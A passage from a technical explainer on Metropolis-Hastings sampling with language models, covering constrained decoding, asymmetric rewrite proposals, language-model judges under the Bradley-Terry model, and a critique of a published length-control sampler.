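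The base distribution P no longer cancels completely, because constrained decoding changes the probabilities. At each position it blocks some tokens and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1. Let W(y) be the product of these totals along a reply. The probability of writing y under constrained decoding is P(y|x)/W(y), and for a complete redraw the acceptance ratio becomes

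R = W(y') / W(y)

The earlier model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Suppose the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.01 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No", and that the grammar blocks nothing else. The sampler then accepts every move from "Yes" to "No" but only one in 90 moves back. In the long run, 91% of the replies open with "No", which is the correct share.

Under a 50-word rule, constrained decoding would likewise block the end-of-text marker until the fiftieth word and then force it. If a reply breaks off mid-sentence, the model gives the marker a tiny probability at that point, so W is tiny too. The chain would almost never move to such a reply from one that finishes properly.

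The researchers compared three rules for choosing where to cut:

- Uniform gives every position the same chance.
- Priority favours positions where the model is unsure what comes next. The chance of a cut is proportional to perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between.
- Restart always cuts at the beginning and redraws the whole reply.

For uniform and priority cuts, W covers only the endings, so the ratio must also include the chance of choosing the same cut in each reply. For uniform cuts, this multiplies the ratio by n/n'. For priority cuts, it multiplies the ratio by the sum of the perplexities along the old reply divided by the sum along the new one. All three rules can cut at the beginning, so they can reach every valid reply.

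In the first experiments, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, with 100 runs per method. They measured Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. In the second set, they generated 100 test files per method for SQLite and for an XML parser. The testing program AFL++ mutated these files for an hour, and the researchers recorded branch coverage, the share of the software's branches that ran. The table gives the results after 10 steps.

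| Method | Reduction in divergence | SQL coverage | XML coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding alone | – | 28.26% | 10.67% |
| Uniform | 2.11 times | 32.93% | 12.16% |
| Priority | 2.42 times | 33.70% | 12.81% |
| Restart | 5.07 times | 32.36% | 12.00% |

The sampler also beat ASAp, an earlier method that corrects constrained decoding by learning which openings lead to invalid text. Its divergence was lower than ASAp's by a factor of 3.99 with the uniform rule, 5.08 with priority and 8.70 with restart. The paper gives two figures for ASAp's SQL coverage, 29.91% in the main text and 28.71% in the appendix, but both are lower than the sampler's coverage with any of the three rules. Grammarinator, which generates files from the grammar without a language model, reached 25.04%.

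With the priority rule, SQL coverage rose from 29.99% after two steps to 32.66% after five and 33.70% after ten. The paper says that five steps capture at least 95% of the ten-step gain, but in its SQL results the share is between 65% and 81%, depending on the rule.

The divergence factors are approximate because the researchers couldn't calculate the divergence from the target, so they used the divergence from the model's own distribution on the replies they had observed. These two divergences differ by an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of the methods but changes the ratio between any two of them.

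### Why restart came closest and priority covered more

Restart carries nothing over from the current reply, yet it came closest to the target, probably because the chains were short and constrained decoding had already distorted the openings of the first replies. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the whole error is in the first word. Restart redraws that word at every step, so the share of "Yes" falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps, towards the target of 9%. If the sampler instead chooses cuts uniformly in 100-token replies, it redraws the first word in only one step in a hundred, and 89% of the replies still open with "Yes" after ten steps.

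Restart may lose this advantage on longer texts. W is a product over the whole reply, so its values for two independent long replies can differ by many orders of magnitude. Once the chain reaches a reply with an unusually high W, it rejects almost every fresh one. A new ending changes only some of the factors, so it tends to change W less. In the experiments, restart still had the lowest divergence on the SQL files, which could be up to 1,024 tokens long, although the differences there were small.

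The rules ranked in the opposite order on coverage. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that priority is better at exploring variants of the same output, which exercise different branches of the code. This fits how priority works, since it cuts where the model has several plausible continuations. But all three chains have the same target, so they would produce equally good test files if they had converged. Priority's lead must therefore come from chains that had not converged. Its lead over uniform is clear on XML but within the error margins on SQL.

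Lower divergence went with higher coverage when the researchers compared the sampler with constrained decoding, but not when they compared the three rules. A user who needs varied test files might prefer priority, while one who needs replies in the right proportions would do better with restart.

The sampler can't compute W with black-box access, because the calculation requires the total probability of the allowed tokens at every position. A commercial interface that enforces a format returns compliant text without those totals, so the user can't correct the distortion.

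### The reverse probability of a prompted rewrite

In the proposals with a manageable reverse probability, the model generates the new text and the old text from the same context. That context is the original prompt for a redraw, the prompt and the shared opening for a suffix proposal, and the text around the gap for a masked model. A prompted rewrite uses two different contexts, because the prompt for the forward move contains y and the prompt for the reverse move contains y'.

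With black-box access, the user can't see q(y'|y) or q(y|y'), and they don't cancel against P. Estimating them by repeated sampling is infeasible. If the old reply has 70 tokens and the model, shown the new reply, would write each of them with probability 1/2, it would reproduce the old reply about once in 10²¹ attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) therefore recommends a proposal whose probability is easy to compute in both directions.

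Returning to the toy example shows how much this can matter. Leave out reply B, and suppose the model turns the 58-word reply C into the 50-word reply A 30% of the time but turns A into C only 3% of the time. For a move from C to A, the correct ratio is

R = (0.100 / 0.067) × (0.03 / 0.3) = 0.15

The sampler should reject 85% of moves from C to A, even though A is exactly the right length, because the proposal suggests A far too often. If the sampler uses only the scores, it accepts all of these moves and one in nine moves from A to C. A then becomes 90 times as common as C, instead of the target's 1.5 times.

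The chain now follows the score multiplied by the rewriting prompt's bias towards each text, and the base distribution P no longer affects the result, although this would look like a success to a user who wants 50 words. If the prompt tends to produce bland wording or delete examples, the results will too, and the acceptance step won't correct this. With more than two replies, the resulting distribution may not have this simple form, because repeated rewriting can cycle through texts in one direction.

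An edit proposal makes the imbalance worse. If the prompt includes "8 words too long", the model is likely to turn C into A. But A has no length error to put in the prompt, so the model is unlikely to turn it back into C. As the instruction fixes the length more reliably, the reverse probability shrinks, and a correct acceptance rule would reject the improvement more often. Gu and colleagues' length-control sampler uses proposals like this.

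*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that reversible edits make it possible to undo a change, but don't make the change and its reverse equally probable. The paper samples training problems that a model finds difficult. A second model alters each problem with an operation that could be undone, and the sampler accepts or rejects the change by comparing difficulty scores. For example, a model asked to add a condition to a problem might choose any of a thousand, while a model asked to remove one might choose among three. Adding a particular condition then has a probability of about 1/1000, and removing it 1/3.

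With q for the rewriting proposal, the factor missing from their rule is

[P(y') × q(y|y')] / [P(y) × q(y'|y)]

This factor equals 1 for every pair only if the proposal by itself satisfies detailed balance with respect to P. A redraw does, but a rewriting prompt generally doesn't. Deng and colleagues leave the factor out and call their rule approximate. Their theoretical guarantee assumes exact samples, which they say the practical chain would not provide even if it ran for longer. Even so, the resulting model reasoned better than one trained on problems without the rewriting steps.

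Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) face the same problem in *SMCEvolve*, which searches for better computer programs. They set the missing factor to 1 and argue that this is close enough when the model changes only a few lines, since the old and new programs then have similar probabilities. That is plausible for some small edits, but two of the method's four proposals rewrite the program from scratch. The paper also cites high acceptance rates, but these are weak evidence because the acceptance rule leaves the factor out and would accept just as often if it were far from 1. The factor can be far from 1, as in the toy example, where it is 1/60 for the move from C to A.

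*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) makes a similar omission by leaving proposal probabilities out of its acceptance rule. A model refines a hypothesis written in ordinary language, and the sampler decides whether to accept the new version by comparing how well the two versions explain a batch of data.

With an open model, a sampler can use prompts and keep the acceptance rule exact. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) reworks expert solutions into text that a model would be more likely to write itself. Its sampler cuts the current solution at a random token, shows the model the opening and the expert's solution, and asks it to continue in its own words. The prompt does not include the removed ending, so the old and new endings share the same context. The sampler scores both endings with and without the prompt and uses all four probabilities in the acceptance ratio.

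This correction removes the prompt's bias toward particular wordings. Over ten steps, the solutions moved steadily closer to the model's own distribution. A model fine-tuned on them answered 66.0% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 61.3% for one trained on single rewrites with no acceptance step. On medical questions, the two models scored almost the same, 45.8% and 45.7%. The researchers relied on the prompt to keep the solutions correct, whereas a length-control sampler can check its constraint by counting words.

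### Choosing and combining proposals

The answers to the four questions differ as follows:

| Proposal | Access | Reverse probability | Replies it can reach | Size of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word edit | Probability of any text | Known | All, unless a hard constraint blocks the path | One word |
| Masked tokens | Masked model's probabilities | Known | Only those with the same number of tokens | One or several tokens |
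| Redraw | Complete replies | Cancels | All | Whole reply |
| Suffix | Continuation of an opening | Cancels | All | About half the reply on average |
| Grammar-constrained ending | Probabilities of all next tokens | Known | All valid ones, if cuts can fall at the start | One token to the whole reply |
| Rewrite or edit, open model | Probability of any text | Computable | Depends on the prompt | A few words to the whole reply |
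| Rewrite or edit, black-box model | Complete replies | Unknown | Depends on the prompt | A few words to the whole reply |

A sampler can combine different proposals. If two proposals each preserve the target under their own acceptance rules, choosing between them at random before every step preserves it too. For instance, a sampler could use suffix proposals to refine a reply and occasionally redraw the whole reply to explore new ones. The choice must not depend on the current reply unless the acceptance ratio accounts for it. If a program redraws only when the reply is more than ten words off the requested length, it can move from a bad reply to a good one by redrawing, but it can't make the reverse move that way.

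Jiang and colleagues choose each proposal according to how well that type of proposal has worked so far. This speeds up the search but makes each step depend on the chain's history, which their paper lists as one of the method's approximations.

An invalid proposal remains invalid when combined with others. For example, adding redraws to a chain of prompted rewrites ensures that it can reach every reply, but the rewrites still bias it away from the target distribution. To correct them, a black-box user would need the probability of one text relative to another. The interface doesn't supply this, but the user can ask a language model to compare the two texts.

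## Can a judge's verdict replace a probability in the acceptance rule?

Some constraints can only be assessed by comparing replies. For example, no simple program can measure how friendly a reply sounds, but a person or a language model can pick the friendlier of two. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. Its verdicts can replace the constraint score f if it picks each reply with the right frequency, but they can't replace the base distribution P, so a judge doesn't correct the bias of prompted rewrites.

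### Barker's rule as a model of choice

Suppose every reply y has a positive strength w(y), and a judge that compares y with y' picks y' with probability

w(y') / (w(y) + w(y'))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if y' is three times as strong as y, the judge picks y' three times in four. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

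Barker reached the same formula in a paper on simulating a plasma of protons and electrons. With a symmetric proposal and a target proportional to w, R is w(y')/w(y), and his acceptance probability, R / (1 + R), becomes the expression above. A sampler can therefore show the judge both replies and move to whichever one the judge picks. This choice serves as the random acceptance step, so the sampler doesn't need to know w.

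To check detailed balance for a symmetric proposal, write down the flow from y to y' when replies follow w:

w(y) × q(y'|y) × w(y') / (w(y) + w(y'))

Swapping y and y' leaves this unchanged, because q(y'|y) = q(y|y'). The flows match in both directions, so the target is w.

With redraws from the model, q(y'|y) is P(y'|x). If replies follow P times w, the flow is

P(y|x) w(y) × P(y'|x) × w(y') / (w(y) + w(y'))

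This is also unchanged by the swap, so the target is P(y|x) w(y). The strength w takes the place of the constraint score.

Take the three toy replies again, and suppose that their strengths for friendliness happen to equal their earlier length scores: 1 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/9 for C. The judge then picks A over C nine times in ten. With redraws, the flows are:

- A to C: 0.375 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0225
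- C to A: 0.250 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225

The chain still converges to shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, but it moves slightly less often than under the Metropolis rule, where these flows were 0.025. If the proposal chose between the other two replies with equal probability, the shares would be 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, and the model's probabilities would not affect them.

Suffix proposals need an extra step because of the length ratio n/n'. The program should move to the candidate only if the judge picks it and a random number between 0 and 1 is below n/n'. For a shorter candidate this ratio is above 1, so only the verdict matters. Without the extra step, long replies would again get too much weight.

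A user can't choose the steepness of w as they can with a score, but they can increase it by requiring the candidate to win two independent comparisons. This squares the chance of moving in each direction, so the ratio between the two directions is also squared and the target becomes P times w².

### From human participants to language models

Psychologists used this equivalence before anyone applied it to language models. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) traces it to the "Markov chain Monte Carlo with people" of Sanborn and Griffiths (2007). A participant sees the current item and a proposed one and picks the better match for some category, and the chosen item becomes the chain's next state. After many choices, the items the chain visits show what the participant associates with the category and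 how much variation they tolerate. A fixed set of test items can't do this well when the items vary in many ways, because the number of combinations to cover grows too quickly.

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) replaced the two-way choice with a slider that the participant uses to adjust one dimension at a time. This method converges faster when there are many dimensions. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, put language models in the participant's place. They found that these adaptive methods recovered the models' representations more efficiently than direct prompting. One of their tasks described colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and GPT-4 could give the missing value as a number.

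Cherep and colleagues extended the approach to images. Their image generator had ten sliders for each subject area, such as faces. At each step, the program moved one slider to a random position and showed a model the old and new images in random order. The model chose the image that better fitted a description such as "trustworthy", and that image became the chain's next state. The models had done badly when asked to set the sliders themselves, because they went back and forth in tiny steps. The main experiments covered 23 descriptions and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with ten chains of 2,000 comparisons for each combination.

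The Bradley-Terry model has to hold only for pairs of images that differ along one slider, because each step changes only one. Cherep and colleagues consider this more plausible than the full assumption, partly because earlier work found that model judges become less reliable when several attributes matter at once. Text has no such sliders, and two independent replies can differ in content, tone and structure together, so redraws require the kind of comparison that this design avoids. Suffix proposals may be easier to judge, since the two replies share an opening.

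### Why a judge can't supply the base distribution

The image sampler proposes slider positions uniformly, so its target is w alone. A text sampler's target also includes P. Redraws account for P because the model writes likely replies more often, but prompted rewrites don't. In the earlier example with only A and C, the model turns C into A ten times as often as A into C. A judge that prefers A at odds of 9 to 1 multiplies that imbalance by 9, so the chain again visits A 90 times as often as C, instead of 1.5 times.

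If the judge is instead asked which text the model would be more likely to write, its answers still need not follow the true ratio of probabilities. Two replies of ordinary length can differ in probability by a factor of 10²⁰. To match this ratio, the judge would have to pick the less likely reply about once in 10²⁰ comparisons. It would also have to account for the two rewrite probabilities, which depend on the prompt.

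### A judge that never changes its mind

The method needs a judge that chooses each option with a probability proportional to its relative strength, instead of always choosing the stronger one. With human participants, it relies on their tendency to do this, which is called probability matching.

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair and ranks all replies consistently, the chain becomes a search that moves to every better candidate and never to a worse one. With redraws, the current reply after ten steps is the best of eleven draws, so the procedure is best-of-n with a comparison in place of a score. In the toy example, the chain has reached A by then with probability 0.69. It eventually reaches A and stays there, although A's correct share is 0.375.

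Temperature can turn one kind of judge into the other. When a judge answers with a single token, a temperature of τ raises the odds of its verdict to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the target becomes P times w². As τ approaches zero, the chain approaches the search. The target therefore depends on the judge's settings as well as the writing model's. This relation between temperature and odds doesn't hold for a judge that reasons first, because its verdict may be almost fixed once it has finished reasoning.

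Judges can also be too random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models difficult choices by assuming that a language model sometimes chooses at random, with equal probability, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry. If the judge in the toy example chooses at random in one comparison out of five, the shares of A, B and C with redraws become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, closer to what the model writes without any constraint.

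### Position bias and inconsistent odds

Many judges favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites earlier findings of this effect and includes presentation order in its model of a language model's choices.

A bias towards the current reply slows the chain and also changes its distribution. Suppose the prompt always lists the current reply first, and the judge's bias doubles the odds of whichever reply comes first. Consider only A and C, with a symmetric proposal. The chain should visit A 9 times as often as C, but it visits A 15.5 times as often, because the bias makes it somewhat less likely to leave C and much less likely to leave A. Listing the candidate first instead lowers the ratio to 5.2.

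Cherep and colleagues randomize the order for each comparison, which stops either position from having a systematic advantage. But averaging over the two orders generally gives choice probabilities that no single w can reproduce exactly. An alternative is to ask in both orders and move only if the candidate wins both times. If the bias multiplies the odds by b in one order, it divides them by b in the other, so b cancels:

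(w(y') / [b × w(y)]) × (b × w(y') / w(y)) = (w(y') / w(y))²

This takes two calls per step and makes the target P times w². It assumes that b is the same for every pair. *BayesJudge* (2026), a method for combining human and model verdicts, makes a similar assumption. It collects verdicts in both orders and estimates one position bias for each judge.

Correcting the order doesn't make verdicts on different pairs consistent. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each three times in four. With a symmetric proposal, the chain's stationary distribution gives each reply a probability of one third, but the chain moves from B to A three times as often as from A to B, so detailed balance fails and no w describes the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and a single underlying reward for each response among the assumptions of Bradley-Terry, and notes that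 real preferences often violate them.

Even a judge with a consistent ranking can fail, because the Bradley-Terry model requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 9 to 1. Taking the majority of three verdicts to reduce noise breaks this rule. It raises the first two odds to 5.4 to 1, so A should beat C at 29 to 1, but the actual odds are 35 to 1. Requiring the candidate to win every comparison preserves the rule.

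A user can test a judge the same way before running a chain, by collecting repeated verdicts on all three pairs in each of a few sets of three replies. With 100 verdicts per pair, each win rate has a standard error of three to four percentage points when the true rate is between 75% and 90%, which is small enough to reveal large inconsistencies. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects judges' inconsistent probabilities before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. But exact sampling requires every pair the chain compares to follow the model, so a good fit to average win rates isn't enough.

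The meaning of w can also be unclear when the judge's standard varies between calls. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on an unobserved context and pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank options by their average chance of winning, not by their expected utility. So a reply that is slightly friendlier under most readings of "friendly" can rank above one that is much friendlier under the others.

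Drawing two replies at a time and keeping each winner, without running the chain, doesn't sample from the target. In the toy example, it gives A, B and C shares of 0.16, 0.38 and 0.46, the same as the chain after one step. *Score-Based Density Estimation* (2025) studies this mismatch for continuous data. It shows how to recover a target from the distribution of winners, but the correction varies from point to point, so changing one overall temperature isn't enough.

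### Noisy scores in the ordinary rule

One can also ask the judge to rate each reply and put the ratio of ratings into the Metropolis rule, as Gu and colleagues' length sampler does. Ratings vary from call to call, which can bias the chain even when they are right on average.

Suppose replies D and E both have a true score of 1, and each step proposes the other reply. The judge always rates D at 1 but rates E at 0 or 2 with equal chance. Under the target distribution, each reply has probability 0.5. If the sampler asks for new ratings at every step, it moves from D to E half the time. From E, it always moves when E's rating is 0 and moves half the time when the rating is 2, so it leaves with probability 0.75. The sampler therefore spends 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%, of its steps at E instead of 50%. The acceptance probability isn't a linear function of the ratings, so errors above and below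 the true score don't cancel.

The pseudo-marginal method fixes this by storing the rating that the current reply received as a candidate and reusing it until the chain moves. In the example, the chain enters E only when E is rated 2, and then leaves half the time. The chain now spends equal time on both replies.

We can show that this works in general by treating the reply y and its rating s as one combined state, where g(s|y) is the probability that y receives rating s. With redraws, the sampler proposes a new state with probability P(y'|x) g(s'|y'). If the target for the combined state is s × P(y|x) × g(s|y), everything in the acceptance ratio cancels except s'/s. Summing the target over all possible ratings gives P(y|x) times the average rating of y, which equals P(y|x) f(y) if that average is f(y).

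The judge's ratings must be non-negative, and their average for each reply must be proportional to the intended score, with the same constant for every reply. A judge that consistently overrates long replies fails this condition, and storing its ratings doesn't correct the bias. The method can also be slow, because one unusually high rating may keep the chain at the same reply for many steps.

A score of the form exp(r) is also too high on average when the estimate of r is noisy, even if that estimate is right on average. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the score is too high by a factor of 1.65. This factor cancels in the acceptance ratio if it is the same for all replies, but if the estimates are noisier for some replies than for others, the sampler favours those replies.

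Following a single pairwise verdict avoids this problem. It is exact if the judge's verdicts fit the Bradley-Terry model, because Barker's rule only requires a random decision with the right probability, and one verdict provides it. Estimating the odds from several verdicts, such as 7 to 3 when the candidate wins seven of ten, and putting them into the Metropolis rule would bring the bias back. The pseudo-marginal method wouldn't remove it, because the estimate belongs to a pair of replies and can't be stored with one of them.

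### Asking a model to accept or reject a coin toss

Verbalized rejection sampling tests whether a language model can carry out an acceptance step when told the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues developed it after finding that models were poor at producing a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. A source of randomness outside the model tosses a fair coin. The prompt describes the target coin and the fair coin, reports the toss, and asks the model to reason and then answer T to accept or F to reject. After a rejection, the process repeats with a new toss.

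Suppose the target coin should show 1 with probability 0.3. The correct procedure accepts every 0 and accepts a 1 with probability 3/7. More generally, it accepts a toss x with probability P(x) / (M Q(x)), where P is the target, Q is the fair coin and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), here 1.4.

The researchers collected 100 accepted tosses for each of 101 target probabilities, using four phrasings of the target. The table shows the average gap between the intended and observed share of ones for Llama 3.1 70B, including variants that separate the effect of the prompt from that of the algorithm.

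| Method | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model produces the 0 or 1 directly | 19.6 |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | 6.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to calculate M | 7.3 |
| Model always judges a 1, with no outside coin | 11.7 |
| The same, with an instruction to calculate M | 18.3 |

With 100 tosses per probability, even a perfect sampler would have an average gap of about 3 points, so roughly half of the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeekV3 and Qwen-2.5 72B also improved, and the gap fell by more than half in most cases across the four models.

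Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the algorithm. The fair coin supplies much of the randomness, and the model has to make a random choice for only one of the two outcomes. For a target of 0.3, an error of 10 percentage points in the probability of accepting a 1 changes the final share of ones by only about 5 points. Better arithmetic doesn't explain the improvement, because in the variant without an outside coin, Llama often left M out of its calculation, and instructing it to include M made the results worse. Some bias remained, mainly for targets between 0.2 and 0.5, where the model didn't accept ones at the correct rate.

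The researchers also proved a bound on the resulting error. If no acceptance probability is off by more than c, the total variation distance from the target (for a coin, the error in the probability of a 1) is at most Mc / (1 − Mc). The same argument applies to whole replies, but M can be large there. If 5% of replies satisfy a hard constraint, M is 20. If a model serving as the acceptance step accepts every compliant reply and 2% of the others, 28% of the replies it accepts are non-compliant, because most of the replies it checks are non-compliant. For a length constraint, a program that counts words would reject all the non-compliant replies.

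## How does the published length-control sampler work, and does it keep detailed balance?

Gu and colleagues count words with a program, so they don't need a judge to score length. They do use a judge for the ratio of the model's own probabilities, which a black-box user can't see. They start from the target f(y) P(y|x) and the full Metropolis-Hastings rule, then replace each hidden term with something they can get by prompting. The resulting sampler usually reaches the requested length, but it doesn't keep detailed balance with respect to that target.

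The first reply comes from an ordinary request that states the target length. For news summaries, the prompt asks for exactly that many words and includes one worked example. For general instructions, it asks for that many words or fewer. P is therefore the distribution of a model that is already trying to meet the constraint. Each later step works as follows:

1. Count the words in the current reply y. If the length is right, stop and return y.
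2. Show the model its reply, tell it how far off the length is, and ask for a corrected version y'.
3. Compute the length scores f(y) and f(y').
4. Show the model both replies and ask it to rate them. Call the totals S(y) and S(y').
5. Move to y' with probability α = min(1, [f(y')/f(y)] × [S(y')/S(y)]). Otherwise keep y.

The length score is 1 divided by the distance from the target:

f(y) = 1 / |length of y − target|

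The score is infinite when the length is exactly right. If the target is a range, such as 50 to 55 words, the score is infinite anywhere inside the range, and outside it the distance is measured to the nearer end.

### A run with a target of 50 words

Suppose the first reply has 58 words and the judge rates each reply out of 50 points.

| Step | Current length | Candidate length | Ratio of length scores | Judge's totals (current, candidate) | Product | Result |
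|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 52 | (1/2) / (1/8) = 4 | 41, 43 | 4.2 | Accept |
| 2 | 52 | 55 | (1/5) / (1/2) = 0.4 | 43, 44 | 0.41 | Accept with probability 0.41 |
| 3 | 52 | 50 | Infinite | Any | Infinite | Accept and stop |

In step 2, the random number happens to be 0.73, which is above 0.41, so the sampler keeps the 52-word reply and tries again.

The judge has little influence on this run. Its ratings change the product by 5% in step 1 and 2% in step 2, while the length scores change it by factors of 4 and 2.5. The candidate in step 1 could be rejected only if the judge gave it less than a quarter of the current reply's total, or 10 points against 41. In step 3 the ratings have no effect, because a 50-word candidate would end the run even with the lowest possible rating.

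### The infinite score

Gu and colleagues explain their score by analogy with constrained optimization, where log P is the quantity to maximize and log f is the constraint. Every candidate before the last one violates the constraint, and the infinite reward ends the search when a candidate satisfies it. They also describe the final reply as the one that maximizes f(y) P(y|x). But a sampler should return each reply with probability proportional to f(y) P(y|x), not search for the maximum. The procedure doesn't find the most probable compliant reply either, because it stops at the first one it finds.

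The infinite score also leaves the target distribution undefined, because the normalizing sum Z is infinite if the model can write even one reply of the right length. A chain that continued past a compliant reply would soon have to divide infinity by infinity. The printed algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps, so a programmer has to add the stopping rule given in the paper's text.

A sensible repair to the definition is to replace infinity with a large number K and let K grow. As K grows, the target puts more of its probability on compliant replies while keeping their relative frequencies from P, so it approaches the hard target, P(y|x)/p. We still need to check whether a run that stops at its first compliant reply draws from that distribution.

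For runs that continue until they succeed, the probability of returning a particular compliant reply y is

P(y|x) + Σ V(u) q(y|u), summed over all non-compliant replies u

The first term covers runs whose first reply is already y. In the second term, V(u) is the average number of steps per run that start from u, and q(y|u) is the chance that the model turns u into y. We don't multiply q(y|u) by an acceptance probability because the sampler accepts every compliant candidate.

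With redraws, q(y|u) equals P(y|x) for every u. The expression then becomes P(y|x) times a constant, so the returned reply is an exact draw from the hard target. This is rejection sampling again, and neither the judge nor the length score affects the result.

With edits, q(y|u) depends on how the model tends to change the reply it is given. Suppose the model would write two 50-word replies equally often from the original prompt, one with an example and one without. When it has to shorten a 58-word reply, cutting the example is the easiest way to lose eight words, so it produces the version without the example 30% of the time and the version with it 10% of the time. Runs that reach either version from this 58-word reply return the one without the example three times out of four, although the hard target gives both the same probability.

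Even an exact acceptance rule wouldn't fix this imbalance. When K is large enough, the acceptance ratio for both 50-word replies is above 1, provided the reverse moves are possible, so either reply is always accepted when proposed. An exact chain corrects the imbalance later by leaving the overproduced reply more often than the other, but this sampler stops before that can happen.

Gu and colleagues limit each run to 15 steps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the open-weight models, they limit each run to 5 steps and sample 16 replies in parallel. Some runs reach the limit and return a reply of the wrong length.

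### Ratings in place of probabilities

To estimate P(y'|x)/P(y|x), the sampler divides the judge's total score for the candidate by its total score for the current reply. For summaries, the judge scores information coverage, fluency, conciseness, coherence and faithfulness from 1 to 10 each. For general instructions, it scores six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, for a maximum of 60 points. Gu and colleagues argue that when a model rates its own samples, it implicitly estimates their probabilities. They have it rate the two replies together because such ratings fluctuate less than separate ones.

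The ratings can't vary nearly as much as the probabilities do. With five qualities, the total ranges from 5 to 50, so the ratio of two totals always lies between 0.1 and 10. Six qualities give the same limits. But if the log probabilities of two 60-token replies differ by only 0.2 nats (natural-log units) per token, each token of the likelier reply is about 22% more probable on average. Over 60 tokens the difference adds up to 12 nats, which makes that reply e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable as the other.

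If the 52-word candidate in step 1 were less likely than the 58-word reply by this factor, the ratio would be 4/160,000 instead of 4.2, even with a symmetric proposal. The sampler would accept the candidate about once in 40,000 attempts. Because the ratings span a narrow range, the sampler can accept candidates that it would almost always reject if it used the true probabilities.

There is evidence that a model's judgements and its probabilities often disagree, so a ratio with the wrong size might also be on the wrong side of 1. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the sentence each model gave the higher probability with the one it preferred when asked. Both methods identified the grammatical sentence with high accuracy, but they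 agreed only weakly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict, even though some of those models differed from it only in their random starting weights. This weakens the case for recovering P by having a model rate its own samples. However, the evidence is indirect, because judging the grammar of a sentence is a different task from rating a summary, and the match improved with model size.

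The judge's comparison also differs from P because P depends on the length request in the original prompt, while the judge's prompt contains only the document or instruction and the two replies. Some of the qualities it is asked to assess add length preferences that aren't in f. Conciseness may favour short summaries, while depth and level of detail may favour long answers. Gu and colleagues write that the prompt for general instructions warns against both length and position bias, but the printed prompt mentions only position. That prompt always lists the candidate first, so any remaining position bias consistently helps or hurts the candidate.

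Even if the ratings were perfectly consistent and the proposal symmetric, the chain would sample from f(y) S(y), which does not include P. A string of random words would receive at least a tenth of the rating of an excellent summary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁹⁶ strings of 49 words, and almost all of them are gibberish. They outnumber good summaries by so much that, despite their lower ratings, a converged chain would almost always be at a meaningless text.

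In practice the sampler returns readable text because the model seldom writes gibberish. This also makes the proposal asymmetric. If the model readily turned a garbled reply into good prose, symmetry would require it to turn that prose back into the same garbled reply equally often.

### The assumption of symmetry

Gu and colleagues assume that the proposal distribution is symmetric because having the model estimate proposal probabilities too would add complexity and amplify the errors. The first version of their sampler therefore uses a neutral prompt, "Please generate a new answer based on the previous one". They argue that the old and new answers are interchangeable in this wording, so q(y'|y) and q(y|y') should be equal and cancel from the acceptance ratio.

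A neutral instruction doesn't make the two proposal probabilities equal, though. For example, if the model ignores the previous answer and writes a new one, it proposes y' from y with probability P(y'|x), and y from y' with probability P(y|x). These are equal only if the model is equally likely to write either answer to x.

Treating such a model as symmetric counts P twice, once when the model proposes a reply and again in the acceptance ratio. Even with the true probabilities in place of the ratings, the chain would sample from f(y) P(y|x)². The toy replies A, B and C would get shares of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5 instead of the target 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. C, the most common reply at 58 words, would get twice its correct share.

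The effect of an unequal proposal is easiest to see with two replies that should appear equally often, one long and one short. Suppose the model turns the long one into the short one with probability 0.6 and makes the reverse change with probability 0.2. A sampler that assumes symmetry accepts every move. The flows then balance only when the chain spends 25% of its time at the long reply and 75% at the short one:

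0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15

The exact rule would accept only a third of the proposed moves from long to short, since 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. With equal shares of long and short, the flows would then match, at 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.1 from long to short and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from short to long.

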